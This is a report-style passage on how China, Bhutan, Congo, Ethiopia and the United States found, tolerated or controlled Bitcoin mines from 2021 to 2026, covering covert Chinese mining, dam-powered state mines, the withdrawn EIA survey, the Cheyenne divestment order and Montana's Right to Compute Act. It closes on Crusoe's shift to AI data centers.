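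Moving the country's remaining 300 megawatts of mining to the oil fields would take about 240 sites, each using 300 Mcf of gas a day. The government would give up its most effective control over miners, cutting their grid power, and would depend on oil companies to report who was using their gas. It may accept this to avoid more blackouts. Miners may be slow to move because few can afford new sites at late-2026 revenue, though cheap gas is one of the few things that could persuade them to move when revenue is that low.

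### China's covert mines in 2025 and 2026

Cambridge's map stops at January 2022. The main source for later years is Hashrate Index, a data service run by the mining company Luxor. According to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026), the service combines data from mining pools with machine sales and the use of its firmware, the software that controls a mining machine. Some other figures are only assumptions, such as the 15 percent share that Ibañez and colleagues assigned to China from February 2022 because they had no newer data.

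| Date | China's share | Hash rate (EH/s) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 46% | about 78 | Cambridge |
| August 2021 | 0% | 0 | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 40 | Cambridge |
| October 2025 | 14.1% | 145 | Hashrate Index |
| January 2026 | 11.7% | 125 | Hashrate Index |
| March 2026 | 12.0% | 120 | Hashrate Index |
| June 2026 | 12.2% | 115 | Hashrate Index |

China had a smaller share of the world's Bitcoin mining in October 2025 than in April 2021, but its illegal mines made nearly twice as many guesses a second as its open industry had. Newer machines need much less power for each guess, so the illegal mines probably used between 1,900 and 2,900 megawatts, or half to three quarters of what the open industry had used.

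In a November 2025 story on the revival, carried by GulfBase (2025), Reuters cited the 14 percent share and an estimate of 15 to 20 percent from CryptoQuant, another data company. A miner in Xinjiang named Wang said that much of the region's energy couldn't be sent elsewhere, "so you consume it in the form of crypto mining", and that new mines were under construction. A source at a machine maker also pointed to a glut of electricity and computing capacity after cash-strapped local governments had built too many data centers. Surplus electricity had also drawn miners to Sichuan's dams ten years earlier.

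Sales by Canaan, the second-largest maker of mining machines, provide a check that doesn't rely on internet addresses. China accounted for 2.8 percent of the company's revenue in 2022 and 30.3 percent in 2024, according to its filings. An unnamed source put the share above 50 percent in the second quarter of 2025. These figures don't prove that the machines stayed in China, because a Chinese buyer can send them abroad. Canaan also said that uncertainty over tariffs had disrupted its American sales, which would raise China's share even if Chinese buyers bought no more than before. Hashrate Index uses sales data too, so it may not be entirely independent of Canaan's figures. Still, it is hard to explain a tenfold increase without many more machines running in China.

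Rumors of police raids in Xinjiang were circulating by October 2025, according to TheMinerMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025). In mid-December Jack Kong, head of the chipmaker Nano Labs, wrote online that at least 400,000 machines had gone offline in China and that the network had lost 100 EH/s in a day. Harper (2025), in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang amid CCP*, confirmed the figure with industry sources.

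The true loss was probably about a fifth of that. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) compared the hash rates reported by individual pools. Two North American pools had the largest drop, about 200 EH/s, during a cold snap that led miners in the United States to cut their power use. Pools of Chinese origin lost about 100 EH/s in total, but within days all of them had recovered except SpiderPool, which was still down by about 20 EH/s.

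Philpot's first-quarter update repeats the figure of 400,000 machines but shows China's hash rate falling by only 20 EH/s, from 145 to 125. Both figures could be right if most of the machines soon restarted. TheEnergyMag said it was plausible that some miners had switched off during the inspections and restarted when the inspectors left.

In February 2026 eight government departments replaced the 2021 circular with a new one, Notice 42. In *中国境内虚拟货币监管新规 42 号文的解读与思考*, a law firm's commentary, 廖 and 夏 (2026) report that the notice orders officials to find and close existing mines and forbids new ones. They find that most of the continuing rules repeat the old text. China's hash rate fell by another 10 EH/s by June, which Philpot attributes to enforcement in Xinjiang. Low revenue may have contributed as much, since the whole network's hash rate fell by 6 percent between March and June while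 China's fell by 4 percent, slightly raising China's share.

### Unable or unwilling to stop it

Liu Honglin, the founder of a Chinese law firm, told Reuters that a state "simply cannot stop such activities completely". That is probably true of small mines. A miner with a few dozen machines in a factory or beside a remote dam can switch them off when an inspector is due, and finding every such site would cost more than most officials would think it was worth.

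It explains an industry of this size poorly. China's mines were still using roughly 1,500 to 2,300 megawatts in June 2026, about as much as a large coal plant supplies. If the average site used 10 megawatts, there would be around 200 of them, each with a power company or station owner who could see where the electricity was going. In 2021 the authorities stopped almost all mining within weeks by giving orders to suppliers like these, and they had the means to do it again.

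Chinese authorities have also not taken the obvious step of policing sales of mining machines. Canaan told Reuters that developing, making and selling the machines is legal in China. A government determined to end mining could require manufacturers to report where they deliver each machine, or forbid domestic sales altogether.

TheEnergyMag's account suggests that miners in remote parts of Xinjiang could carry on as long as they kept quiet. The December inspections may have followed boasts on Chinese social media about the mines. China's planning agency did not respond when Reuters asked about the revival, according to Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban*.

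Venezuela is an even clearer case of a government applying its mining ban selectively. It reaffirmed a total ban in May 2026, yet the country's hash rate rose by about a fifth in the second quarter. Philpot's explanation is that the state itself does most of the mining, with power the grid can't use, and enforces the ban against private miners who strain the supply to homes. A Chinese province with power it can't export has a similar reason to make exceptions, though nobody has shown that the Chinese state owns covert mines.

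Beijing may care less about stopping Bitcoin mining than it did in 2021, when miners were competing with factories for scarce electricity. Notice 42 gives provincial governments the main responsibility for enforcement, according to *Virtual Currency Business Faces a New Round of Sweeping Crackdowns* (Xie, Zhang and Li, 2026). Some of those governments have surplus electricity and half-empty data centers that miners will pay to use.

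## Mines at remote dams in Bhutan, Congo and Ethiopia after 2021

China's ban sent miners abroad in search of cheap power, and many found it in Ethiopia, which was building Africa's largest hydropower dam. By then, Bhutan's government and a national park in eastern Congo were already mining with their own hydropower. In each of these three places, one organization owned the dams and nobody could mine without its consent, whereas a miner in Sichuan who fell out with a station owner could move to another owner's station.

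### Bhutan's undisclosed mines

Bhutan, a Himalayan kingdom, exports hydropower to India. Its sovereign wealth fund, Druk Holding and Investments, owns the company that runs most of the country's dams. The fund entered bitcoin mining in 2019, according to Brookings, and told the public nothing about it for four years.

The fund's mining was secret until 2023, when Forbes found the fund listed as a client in the records of two bankrupt crypto lenders, BlockFi and Celsius, according to the news site ForkLog. The fund then confirmed that it was mining and said it had started when a bitcoin cost about $5,000, according to No BS Bitcoin's *The Kingdom Of Bhutan Confirms It Has Been Mining Bitcoin*.

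In November 2023, Forbes identified what appeared to be four undisclosed mines in Bhutan, according to Business Insider's *Remote mountain Kingdom of Bhutan is operating secret, state-owned Bitcoin mining facilities* (2023). Its reporters relied on images from Planet Labs, Google Earth and Satellite Vu, which measures heat from orbit, and on sources who knew about the fund's crypto investments. Some images showed long mining units and cooling equipment in dense forest. Others showed high-capacity power lines and transformers, according to The Kashmir Monitor's *Bhutan Runs Secret State-Owned Bitcoin Mining Facilities in Remote Mountainous Region*.

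The reporters already knew that the mines existed and who owned them, which anyone searching for unknown AI sites would not. Trade and power statistics might have revealed the mines earlier. Sumability's *Bhutan Secretly Built Large Bitcoin Mines Using Hydropower*, a brief summary of the Forbes investigation, mentions $220 million of mining equipment imported from China and a 63 percent rise in industrial power use in 2022. India might also have noticed that Bhutan had less power to sell, but a dry year would have had the same effect.

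Bitdeer's mine in Bhutan was publicly known from the start. The Nasdaq-listed company signed an agreement with the fund in May 2023 for a $500 million mining project. ForkLog reported that the plan was for 600 megawatts, more than the rest of Bhutan used. Bitdeer finished building at the town of Gedu that July, and satellite images suggested a capacity of about 100 megawatts. Journalists thought the fund's own mines might be smaller than Bitdeer's.

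Bhutan's bitcoin is now easier to track than its mining machines, because anyone can watch a wallet on the public ledger once an analyst has identified its owner. In September 2024 Arkham, a company that identifies wallet owners, attributed about 13,000 bitcoin to the government. In August 2026 the government moved 490.87 bitcoin, worth $32.74 million, to another wallet, according to SunOnline's *Bhutan'un 32.7 Million Dollar ge Bitcoin Aa Wallet thakakah Badhalukoffi* (2026). Such a transfer may precede a sale, but the ledger alone doesn't show whether one took place.

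The government no longer hides its interest in mining. The fund's chief executive, Ujjwal Deep Dahal, discussed its plans with Fortune (2025), which described cheap hydropower as a basis for investment in both bitcoin mining and data centers. Brookings lists crypto mining and a new city on the Indian border as the two unorthodox ways Bhutan hopes to speed up its growth.

Bhutan's government operated its mines and could have turned them off at any time. A foreign government that wanted them closed would have had to discover them and then persuade Bhutan to give up the income.

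### A national park with a power plant

Virunga National Park, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, started mining Bitcoin in September 2020, nine months before Sichuan's mines closed. The Congolese state provides about 1 percent of the park's operating budget, according to No BS Bitcoin's *Congo National Park Relies on Hydro Powered Bitcoin Mine*. Tourism brought in about 40 percent of the park's revenue until militia attacks and disease kept visitors away, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Mining Is Proving To Be A Lifeline*.

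The park had opened three hydropower plants since 2013, at Matebe, Mutwanga and Luviro, CriptoNoticias reported. The Luviro plant can generate 14.6 megawatts, according to the conservation group Re:wild. The park had planned to connect customers to it gradually, but that work had stopped. The park's director, Emmanuel de Merode, turned to mining to earn money from the plant in the meantime, The Block reported in *Congo national park’s bitcoin mining bet saved it from going bust*.

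De Merode's partner was Sébastien Gouspillou, a French mining entrepreneur who helped the park buy second-hand machines. The site grew to ten containers, according to Mariblock, a news site that covers crypto in Africa. Three belonged to the park and seven to Gouspillou and other investors.

By a rough estimate, the park's own three containers would have taken in nearly $160,000 a month. This assumes that each drew 0.6 megawatts, the average for Crusoe's modules, and earned 12 US cents per kilowatt-hour, as Upstream's old machines did at one well in 2021. At the hashprice of December 2026, the same machines would earn about $10,000 a month. De Merode told MIT Technology Review that the park had been "lucky — for once" to start just before the price of bitcoin took off.

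The money helped pay for salaries, roads and water pumps. De Merode hopes that electricity will also create jobs and give local people an alternative to joining militias. Jason Stearns, a former UN investigator and a friend of de Merode, doubts this. In NYU CIC's *Gorillas, militias, and Bitcoin*, he warns that militias can profit from hydropower too, and rejects the idea that a free market will bring peace.

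Mining employs so few people that the mine itself could do little to prove Stearns wrong. A better test is whether cheap power brings in other employers, such as the park's chocolate factory. The World Economic Forum's *This chocolate factory is powered by a net-zero bitcoin mine* shows the factory running on electricity from the same plants. De Merode has acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of people, probably millions, bear the burden of protecting the park while they wait for any benefit.

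The Virunga Foundation, which runs the park, owns the electricity company, so it could have cut off all ten containers, including those owned by the investors. No national grid operator was involved. Outsiders knew about the mine because de Merode invited a journalist to see it. An inspector from the capital would have had to cross an area where armed groups kill park rangers. An owner who wanted to keep the mine secret could probably have done so for years.

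### Gridless and the village power plant

Gridless, a Kenyan company, mines on a much smaller scale beside hydropower plants that supply villages in Kenya, Malawi and Zambia. One of its sites is at Zengamina in northwestern Zambia, where the plant's capacity is about a megawatt at most.

A village plant has to be large enough for future demand, so in its early years much of its power has no buyer. Gridless buys that power and turns machines off when the villagers need more. A half-megawatt mine with fairly efficient machines would take in about $480 a day before costs at the December 2026 hashprice. That is little money for a mining company, but it is useful to a plant whose other customers mostly need power for a few light bulbs and a phone charger.

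Gridless publicizes its work, and villagers can easily see the container of fans beside their power plant. The plant's operator can disconnect the mine immediately, and would have to answer to the villagers if it ran while their power was out.

### Ethiopia's surplus

Ethiopia's mines are far larger, and most of them are not at dams. Ethiopian Electric Power (EEP), the state utility, runs all the country's operating power plants, according to the Ministry of Water and Energy's *Ethiopian Energy Outlook 2025* (2025). The biggest is the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam on the Blue Nile, with a planned capacity of 5,150 megawatts. As the dam's first turbines came into service, EEP had power to sell and the country was short of foreign currency.

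In 2023 Ethiopia's cybersecurity agency, the Information Network Security Agency, opened a licensing program for miners, although cryptocurrency trading remained illegal. The Energy Mag's *Ethiopia Intends to Wind Down Bitcoin Mining Citing Grid Strain* (2025) counted 21 companies with power contracts by August 2025, of which 19 were foreign-owned, mostly with Chinese capital. Many had left China after it banned mining, according to Renewables Rising's *Crypto mining to double Ethiopia's energy use*.

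Addis Fortune reported that Phoenix Group, from the United Arab Emirates, ran 132 megawatts in late 2025. China's BIT Mining had 35 megawatts and planned to reach 51.

Most of Ethiopia's mines are near the main transmission lines around Addis Ababa, the capital, so their power was already reaching the country's largest city. The Deep Dive's *Hydropower To Bitcoin* reports that EEP described the power it sold to miners as having been "wasted due to a lack of transmission infrastructure", but the shortage was in local wiring. The ministry's report estimates that 68 percent of the population lives within five kilometers of the grid, while only 22 percent has a legal, metered connection. A utility can connect one mine much faster than the tens of thousands of homes that would use the same power.

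The surplus was also smaller than EEP's description implies. The ministry's report calls the balance of supply and demand "tight" and records an average of 39 power interruptions a month for large users. It does not settle whether exports, household connections or water pumps would be a better use of the electricity.

Miners used 27 percent of Ethiopia's electricity output in the year to July 2025. Hadji (2025), in *Ethiopia’s Grid Feeds 27% to Mining*, put the country's total output at 29,480 gigawatt-hours, so the mines drew about 900 megawatts on average. A later claim that the mines at full capacity use nearly a third of Ethiopia's 9,752 megawatts of generating capacity is probably a mistake, because that would be over 3,000 megawatts and the whole country's output averaged only about 3,400 in 2024/25. A third of the electricity actually generated is much more plausible.

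### A freeze that didn't stop the growth

The authorities suspended new mining licenses in March 2025, and on August 7 EEP's chief executive, Ashebir Balcha, announced that the utility would sign no more mining contracts and intended to end the existing ones. Ashebir called mining a temporary way to earn foreign currency. According to Mariblock, 25 mining companies were operating at the time and nearly 20 were on a waiting list.

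A year later, 31 companies were operating and 39 had contracts, according to Capital Newspaper's *El Niño drought threatens Ethiopian power supply to crypto miners* (2026). Some may have signed before the freeze and started later. EEP's income from mining also rose, from $220 million in 2024/25 to more than $300 million in 2025/26. That was about 35 percent of its revenue, more than from any other customer group, which helps explain why the utility was slow to carry out its plan.

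Miners had been paying Ethiopian Electric Power (EEP) a flat 3.14 US cents per kilowatt-hour, and an industry advocate said EEP had promised no increase for five years. In October 2025, EEP told miners the average price would rise to 4 cents in December, 5 cents in July 2026 and 6.5 cents in July 2027. The new tariff also gave miners a discount whenever EEP delivered less power than agreed.

### From 98 percent to 23

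EEP had agreed to deliver 98 percent of the contracted power, but in 2026 it cut supply to 75 percent, then 50, and by late August to 23. Drought had reduced flows into the reservoirs by about a fifth. *Ethiopia Cuts Power Supply to Data Mining Firms by 75%, CEO Reveals* (Yaregal, 2026) reported that the miners complained and that Ashebir refused to restore their power "while leaving our people in the dark". In September EEP said it might terminate the contracts if the drought worsened.

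The cuts cost EEP a lot of money. In the first quarter of the 2026/27 fiscal year, which began in July, "technology companies" provided 26.7 percent of its domestic revenue, according to Capital Newspaper's *EEP's power export revenue reaches $76.62 million in the first quarter* (2026). If nearly all of these companies were miners, they paid about 6.5 billion birr, roughly half their average quarterly payment the year before.

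BitFuFu, another Nasdaq-listed mining company, could lose the money and machines it has put into an Ethiopian site. In October 2024 it agreed to buy a majority stake in the owner of the 80-megawatt site, and it has since paid $4.1 million and installed about 13,700 machines. The purchase was still incomplete on September 28, 2026, when the site's power supplier gave the local company ten days to pay its overdue bills and threatened to seize assets pledged as security. Capital Newspaper's *BitFuFu evaluates terminating $4.1M Ethiopian bitcoin mining deal amid power dispute* (2026) reported that BitFuFu might go to arbitration and demand its machines back.

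BitFuFu values all of the machines at $1.74 million, or $127 each, which might not cover the cost of packing them, flying them to another country and installing them there. Running them where they are looks unprofitable. At full power they make 1.57 × 10^18 guesses a second, which would bring in about $30,000 a day at the December 2026 hashprice. Even if they used only 23 joules per terahash, their electricity would cost about $43,000 a day at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. It would have cost about $27,000 at the old electricity price, so the increase alone could close a mine like this, even if the rains returned.

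### Control from the power plant

EEP cut the miners' supply by three-quarters within months, without needing to inspect their sites or find out who owned the machines. Alberta's regulators took longer to close some plants of a few megawatts, because each had its own gas and engines.

A dam's owner can act this quickly only if it wants to. EEP had announced in 2025 that it would phase out mining, but its income from miners kept growing until it needed the water for other customers. It then acted to ration electricity, not because of what the miners were computing. If the miners had been willing to pay more than households and the government had put revenue first, EEP could have used the same control over the grid to keep the mines running through the drought.

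A dam owner also has less reason to give up a mine if nobody else can use the power. EEP could send its electricity to homes and factories in Addis Ababa. At Luviro, the Virunga Foundation would first have had to build lines to new customers in a conflict zone. Until it did, disconnecting the mine would only have sent more water past the turbines.

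## Counting, screening and protecting mines in the United States, 2023 to 2026

By January 2022 the United States did more than a third of the world's Bitcoin mining, but no federal agency had a list of the mines. Ethiopia's state utility could have made one from its own contracts, but American miners bought power from many utilities or generated their own, and private contracts often kept a large mine's consumption secret, according to Truthout. In early 2024 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, ordered miners to report how much electricity they used, but it had to give up within weeks.

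### How EIA found 137 mines

EIA had already tried to estimate the miners' electricity use without their help. *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), published that February, used two methods. The first took the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's estimate that Bitcoin mining worldwide had used between 67 and 240 terawatt-hours in 2023, and assumed that 38 percent of it took place in the United States. That gave 25 to 91 terawatt-hours, or 0.6 to 2.3 percent of the country's electricity. The 38 percent was Cambridge's figure for January 2022, so it was two years out of date.

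For the second method, the analysts searched for mines in trade publications, company accounts, news stories and mining companies' letters to members of Congress. They found 137 mines and identified the maximum power draw of 101 of them, which totaled 10,275 megawatts. If those 101 mines ran at 80 percent of capacity, they would use about 70 terawatt-hours a year, toward the top of the first method's range.

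The 101 mines averaged about 100 megawatts each, roughly 80 times as much as a mine that runs on 300 Mcf of gas a day. EIA had evidently found mostly large mines. Few sites as small as Crusoe's oil-field mines would appear in a company's accounts or a newspaper.

Omitting small mines hardly affects the national total. Two hundred missing mines of 1.25 megawatts each would add 2.4 percent to the capacity that EIA found. But the list would be of little use to an official who wanted to know what was running at a particular oil well.

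EIA's regular surveys of power plants helped track mining at a few sites. At five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania, output rose sharply from 2021, when miners moved in, and the plants used a growing share of their power on site. But the surveys covered only grid-connected plants of at least 1 megawatt, so they left out the generators on oil pads.

### The survey that EIA withdrew

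Federal law lets EIA demand information from any company engaged in "major energy consumption", Truthout reported. Before it sends a new compulsory questionnaire, the agency normally has to invite public comment and get approval from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews federal paperwork. This time EIA asked for emergency clearance, which let it skip the comment period, and received it on January 26, 2024. It planned to collect data monthly from February to July. The survey covered 82 mining companies, according to *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey* (Rowe, 2024).

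On February 22, the mining company Riot Platforms and a trade association, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued EIA and its parent department. They accused the government of "contrived and self-inflicted urgency" and "invasive government data collection", according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2024). A federal judge extended the response deadline by 14 days, and the two sides settled on March 1. Rowe (2024), in *Department of Energy drops emergency survey of Bitcoin miners after legal backlash*, reported that the government was scrapping the survey. EIA also agreed to destroy the answers it had already received and to seek public comment before any new attempt, according to Blockworks' *EIA to drop emergency bitcoin miner survey following court battle*. EIA discontinued the collection, according to a notice on its own estimate.

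The miners had a good procedural argument, because EIA had had time to request the data in the ordinary way. American mining had been growing rapidly since 2019, and members of Congress had been asking for data since 2022. The government lost its data because of how it had asked for it, and the case ended before any court ruled on whether EIA had a right to the information.

A completed survey would still have missed small miners unknown to EIA, but it would have shown how much power the known companies used, and perhaps where their lesser-known sites were.

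### Voluntary surveys of data centers

In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* still listed better tracking of mines among the federal government's options. By then EIA had moved on to data centers in general. In March 2026 EIA (2026) announced three pilot surveys, one in Texas, one in Washington State, and one covering Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It had identified 196 companies with data centers in those areas and asked each to report on at least one data center.

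Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) complained that the pilots were entirely voluntary and covered only a fraction of the country's data centers. A company could also report only on its most presentable site. EIA administrator Tristan Abbey told Kearney, of Reuters, that the agency would assemble a "patchwork quilt" of information before launching a full survey. That caution is understandable after what had happened in 2024.

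The survey's questions were more useful for finding off-grid sites than its choice of companies. In an April 9 letter to Warren, EIA (2026) said the topics included behind-the-meter generation, annual electricity use, floor space and cooling. The survey's definition of a data center covered "dedicated buildings or delineated portions" of buildings that mainly house servers, which might exclude a container on an oil pad.

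EIA planned a second round of pilots in at least three more states and expected to finish both rounds by September 30, 2026. It would then develop a compulsory survey, this time with public comment. The ordinary procedure allows at least 90 days for comments, so if EIA kept to that sequence, companies would probably not have to answer before 2027, three years after the emergency survey. In the meantime, AI companies built on a far larger scale than the miners ever had.

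### A mine beside a missile base

Ten weeks after EIA dropped its survey, President Biden ordered the owners of a mine in Cheyenne, Wyoming, to clear the site and sell it. The mine was within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base, which controls nuclear-armed missiles. Federal Register's *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Real Property of Cheyenne Leads* (2024), the published text of the order, names the owner as MineOne Partners, a British Virgin Islands company ultimately controlled by Chinese nationals.

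MineOne's mine was in a business park, not a remote area. The company bought the 12-acre site in June 2022. According to Wyoming Public Media (2024), the owners said they chose it because they had a deal with a local power company. The power company therefore knew about the mine, and passers-by could see it. But federal security officials do not automatically learn from a power contract or a land sale who ultimately owns the buyer.

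In 2018 Congress gave the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury Secretary, authority over foreign purchases of land near sensitive military sites. Filing is voluntary for such purchases, and MineOne filed only after a CFIUS team that looks for unreported deals had investigated "as a result of a public tip", according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Statement on the President's Decision Prohibiting the Acquisition by MineOne* (2024). The order gives the same account.

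Neither document says who sent the tip, but the press had already reported a warning from Microsoft, which had a data center next door that supported the Pentagon. Microsoft's national security team wrote to CFIUS in August 2022, warning that the mine's location could let China "pursue full-spectrum intelligence collection operations" (The Japan Times, 2023). CFIUS probably learned of the mine two months after the purchase because the neighbor happened to employ people who look for such threats, and an oil well in Montana is unlikely to have a neighbor like that.

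It is hard to judge from the public record whether the mine was a real threat. In the New York Times investigation *Across U.S., Chinese Bitcoin Mines Draw National Security Scrutiny*, Dance and Forsythe (2023) found no tie between the Cheyenne mine's owners and the Chinese government. Biden's order refers only to equipment "potentially capable" of helping with surveillance and to owners who "might take action" against national security. That was enough under section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president block a foreign purchase without proof of wrongdoing.

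CFIUS can also let a risky deal stand if the owner agrees to conditions, but the law requires that the agreement be effective and that officials can verify and monitor it. The committee decided that no agreement with MineOne would meet those requirements. The Treasury did not explain why in detail, but its assistant secretary for investment security, Paul Rosen, said that CFIUS expects "complete, accurate, and timely information", which suggests that officials didn't trust what the company had told them.

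The order immediately barred MineOne from its own site except to comply. The company had 90 days to remove every machine, structure and utility connection it had added, and 120 days to sell the site. It had to report its progress every week, and federal staff could inspect its accounts, computers and premises anywhere in the country. Alberta's regulators, who waited more than a year for Link Global's accounts, had no comparable powers.

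The order was the first time a president had blocked a real estate deal, according to Morrison Foerster's *President Biden Orders Cryptocurrency Miner to Divest Property Near Missile Base*. MineOne had agreed the week before to sell this site and another to CleanSpark, an American mining company, for $18.75 million in cash, CoStar News reported. The price did not include the mining equipment, so CleanSpark was presumably paying mostly for access to power.

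CFIUS had to approve the buyer, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Former Chinese Crypto Mine Near Cheyenne Air Force Base* (2024). The sale closed in mid-September, around when the 120 days ran out. CleanSpark's chief executive, Zach Bradford, announced it to state legislators, one of whom replied "outstanding", according to Wyoming Public Media (2024). Wyoming had passed 13 laws since 2018 to attract crypto and blockchain businesses.

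The order removed the foreign owner but not foreign machines. By December 2024 the site was empty, and a critic in Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Bitcoin Company Gets $4.1 Million In Chinese Crypto Mine Settlement* (2024) said that CleanSpark had also bought Chinese mining computers. These would have been hard to avoid. Bitmain, the Chinese manufacturer, claimed 90 percent of the world market in a presentation that Dance and Forsythe cite, so if the machines themselves were dangerous, almost every large mine in the country was a risk.

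Dance and Forsythe identified Chinese-owned mines in at least 12 states, which together used as much electricity as 1.5 million homes. At full power, the Cheyenne mine would have used as much electricity as 55,000 homes, less than 4 percent of that total. The reporters often had to trace ownership through layers of shell companies. One project in Arkansas involved at least eight companies, and residents used public records to connect it to a property company in Shanghai.

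CFIUS could act in Cheyenne because the owner was foreign and the land was next to a missile base. It had no general authority over mines, so it could not have intervened if an American company had put the same machines on the same land.

### State laws that protected miners

Cities and counties are mainly responsible for routine oversight of a mine's noise, location and buildings, but several states limited that power. Arkansas and Montana passed "right to mine" laws in 2023, and Oklahoma followed in 2024. These laws generally stopped local governments from singling out mines in zoning and noise rules. The Satoshi Action Fund, a bitcoin advocacy group, wrote model bills and promoted them in state legislatures.

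Supporters argued that a mine is a business like any other and should face the same limits as a factory or a data center. This is partly fair, but a county's general rules may not cover constant outdoor noise, and a rural county may have no noise rules at all. In those counties, a ban on special rules for mines leaves neighbors with no rule limiting the noise.

The Oklahoma law passed quietly with help from a crypto advocacy group, according to *Data Centers Got You Worried* (2025), a report by the Tulsa news site The Pickup. By November 2025, the law had caused what the site called a "headache" for one Oklahoma town.

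Arkansas changed course within about a year. In 2024, after residents complained about noise and the press reported on Chinese owners, its legislature gave local governments back much of their power over noise, required miners to apply for a state permit, and restricted foreign ownership. The state's Oil and Gas Commission wrote the detailed rules.

Yunpeng Li and Qimin Chen soon sued Arkansas over the ownership limits, calling the 2024 law and the commission's rules discriminatory, according to Arkansas Business' *Crypto Mining Lawsuit Sparks Debate Over Regulation & Ownership*. The newspaper wrote that the state seemed determined to keep Chinese-born Americans from owning mines, and that Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders's effort to regulate the industry had been "tough going".

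The permit requirement may be more useful than the ownership limits. A state that licenses every mine has a list of them, which EIA failed to get for the whole country. Unlicensed operators would be missing from the list, as Alberta's record suggests, but an inspector who found a mine could check whether it had a permit.

### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana, by contrast, extended its protection of bitcoin mining to computing in general in 2025 with the Right to Compute Act, the first law of its kind in the country. The act treats the use of computers, including those in data centers, as an exercise of constitutional rights such as property and free expression. Government restrictions on that use must be narrowly tailored to a "compelling governmental interest".

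This is a much harder test than local officials usually face. American courts apply a similar test when a government limits a fundamental right such as free speech. To defend an ordinary zoning decision, a county usually has to show only that it acted reasonably. For example, it can keep a slaughterhouse out of a residential street because it doesn't belong there. Under the Montana act, the county would need a stronger reason to keep out a data center.

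Yellowstone County's commissioners were unsure whether they could regulate a 5,000-acre data center that Quantica Infrastructure proposed at Broadview in August 2025, according to Vanderby (2026), in *How Montana's 'Right to Compute Act' stymies data center regulation*. "We don't know what we have the power to do," the commission's chair, Mark Morse, said in September 2026. Residents worried about water and electricity rates, and more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require that two-thirds of county voters approve any data center.

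A new citizen initiative would have required the county to disclose "immediately" any communication between its employees and the data center industry, and to produce electronic copies. Tollefson (2026), in *Yellowstone County sues over initiative aimed at Quantica data center*, reported in October that the county had gone to court because it believed the wording was not legally valid. The county was still unsure what it could do with the information.

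Officials in and around Missoula, in western Montana, moved to regulate data centers despite the act. Missoula County's commissioners voted unanimously in July 2026 for a one-year moratorium on data center proposals (Amestoy 2026, *Missoula County approves one-year pause in data center development*). In November they accepted a study of the effects of data centers and told their staff to draft new zoning rules (Fairbanks 2026, *Missoula County moves forward with data center regulations*).

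The city of Missoula acted sooner and drew the first challenge. Volheim (2026) reported in *Local Missoula AI company files lawsuit against the City of Missoula* that the city council amended the zoning code in October 2026 to restrict data centers within city limits, and that a lawsuit followed within weeks. The plaintiff, CubCloud AI, is a local company that wants to expand. The Goldwater Institute, an Arizona group that litigates for limited government, represents it.

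*Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions* (Fairbanks, 2026) reports CubCloud's argument that the city has no compelling interest in stopping its expansion and that a blanket restriction is not narrowly tailored. Dave Roland of the Goldwater Institute said that the city targeted data centers because it "considers them the wrong type of business". On this view, if the city were worried about noise, light or pollution, it could limit them directly, and a small company that caused none of them could keep operating.

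This argument is strong against a ban that treats a small local firm like a 5,000-acre project, but weaker against a rule that applies only above a certain size. A large data center can strain a town's water or power supply without making any noise, and by the time officials can measure the harm, the data center has been built. A court would have to decide whether preventing such harm is a compelling interest, and how certain officials must be that it will happen. Until a court does, a cautious county has good reason to do nothing, because any restriction might lead to a lawsuit it has to pay to defend.

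The act weakens land-use approval, because a county that stops requiring approval for fear of a lawsuit also stops receiving applications. It doesn't help anyone conceal a data center.

### More than 20 mines in eastern Montana

People in eastern Montana were already learning of crypto mines only after they had been set up. In September 2026, Alex Mitchell of the Billings Gazette reported that more than 20 had appeared along the edges of the Bakken, an oil-bearing rock formation that lies mostly under North Dakota and extends into Montana. MATR excerpted the story in *More than 20 cryptomines have popped up in Montana along Bakken's edges* (2026). The mines' location suggests that many of them run on oil-field gas.

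One mine was going up about half a mile from Karen Boehler's home of 20 years beside the Yellowstone River. Workers were already building the base when she heard about it. Her grandchildren used to play on a gravel bar there and dig up buffalo skulls, and she told Mitchell that the family would now be doing that in noise-canceling headphones.

These mines may have been licensed and operating openly. Montana issues air permits for large engines, as it did for Crusoe in 2024, and each oil company knew what was on its own lease. But that information was in separate files and offices, and the neighbor had none of it. EIA's 2024 search found only 137 mines in the whole country, so more than 20 in one part of Montana is a lot. Some may be newer than EIA's list, and others were probably too small for EIA to notice.

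Broadview's residents, by contrast, knew about the proposed data center early enough to organize petitions against it, since a 5,000-acre project is hard to hide. But their county didn't know whether it could act. Near the Bakken, Boehler's county might not have been able to stop the mine even with an earlier warning, given the 2023 law, but she could have asked for quieter fans or a different site.

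A notice requirement would probably be the easiest rule to defend in Montana. Miners would have to tell the county and the nearest households what they are building and who owns it, but they could still build. This would restrict computing far less than Missoula's zoning change does. Alberta's power plant checklist already requires something similar.

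## Crusoe's move to AI data centers and the off-grid AI sites of 2025 and 2026

Crusoe's founders, Lochmiller and Cavness (2025), wrote in *Powering the Future of AI, Responsibly* that they set out in 2018 to power high-performance computing in general, not just bitcoin mining, with energy that would otherwise be wasted. They published this on the day they announced the sale of the mining business, when it suited them to present mining as a first step toward AI.

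### How much AI ran at the wells

Some AI computing probably did run on flare gas. In its sale announcement, Crusoe said that it first used the containers for bitcoin and later ran AI work on clusters of GPUs, the programmable chips that most AI developers use. Crusoe gave figures for the number of containers, their power capacity, the gas they had used and the emissions they had avoided, but not for the number of GPUs, which suggests that there weren't many.

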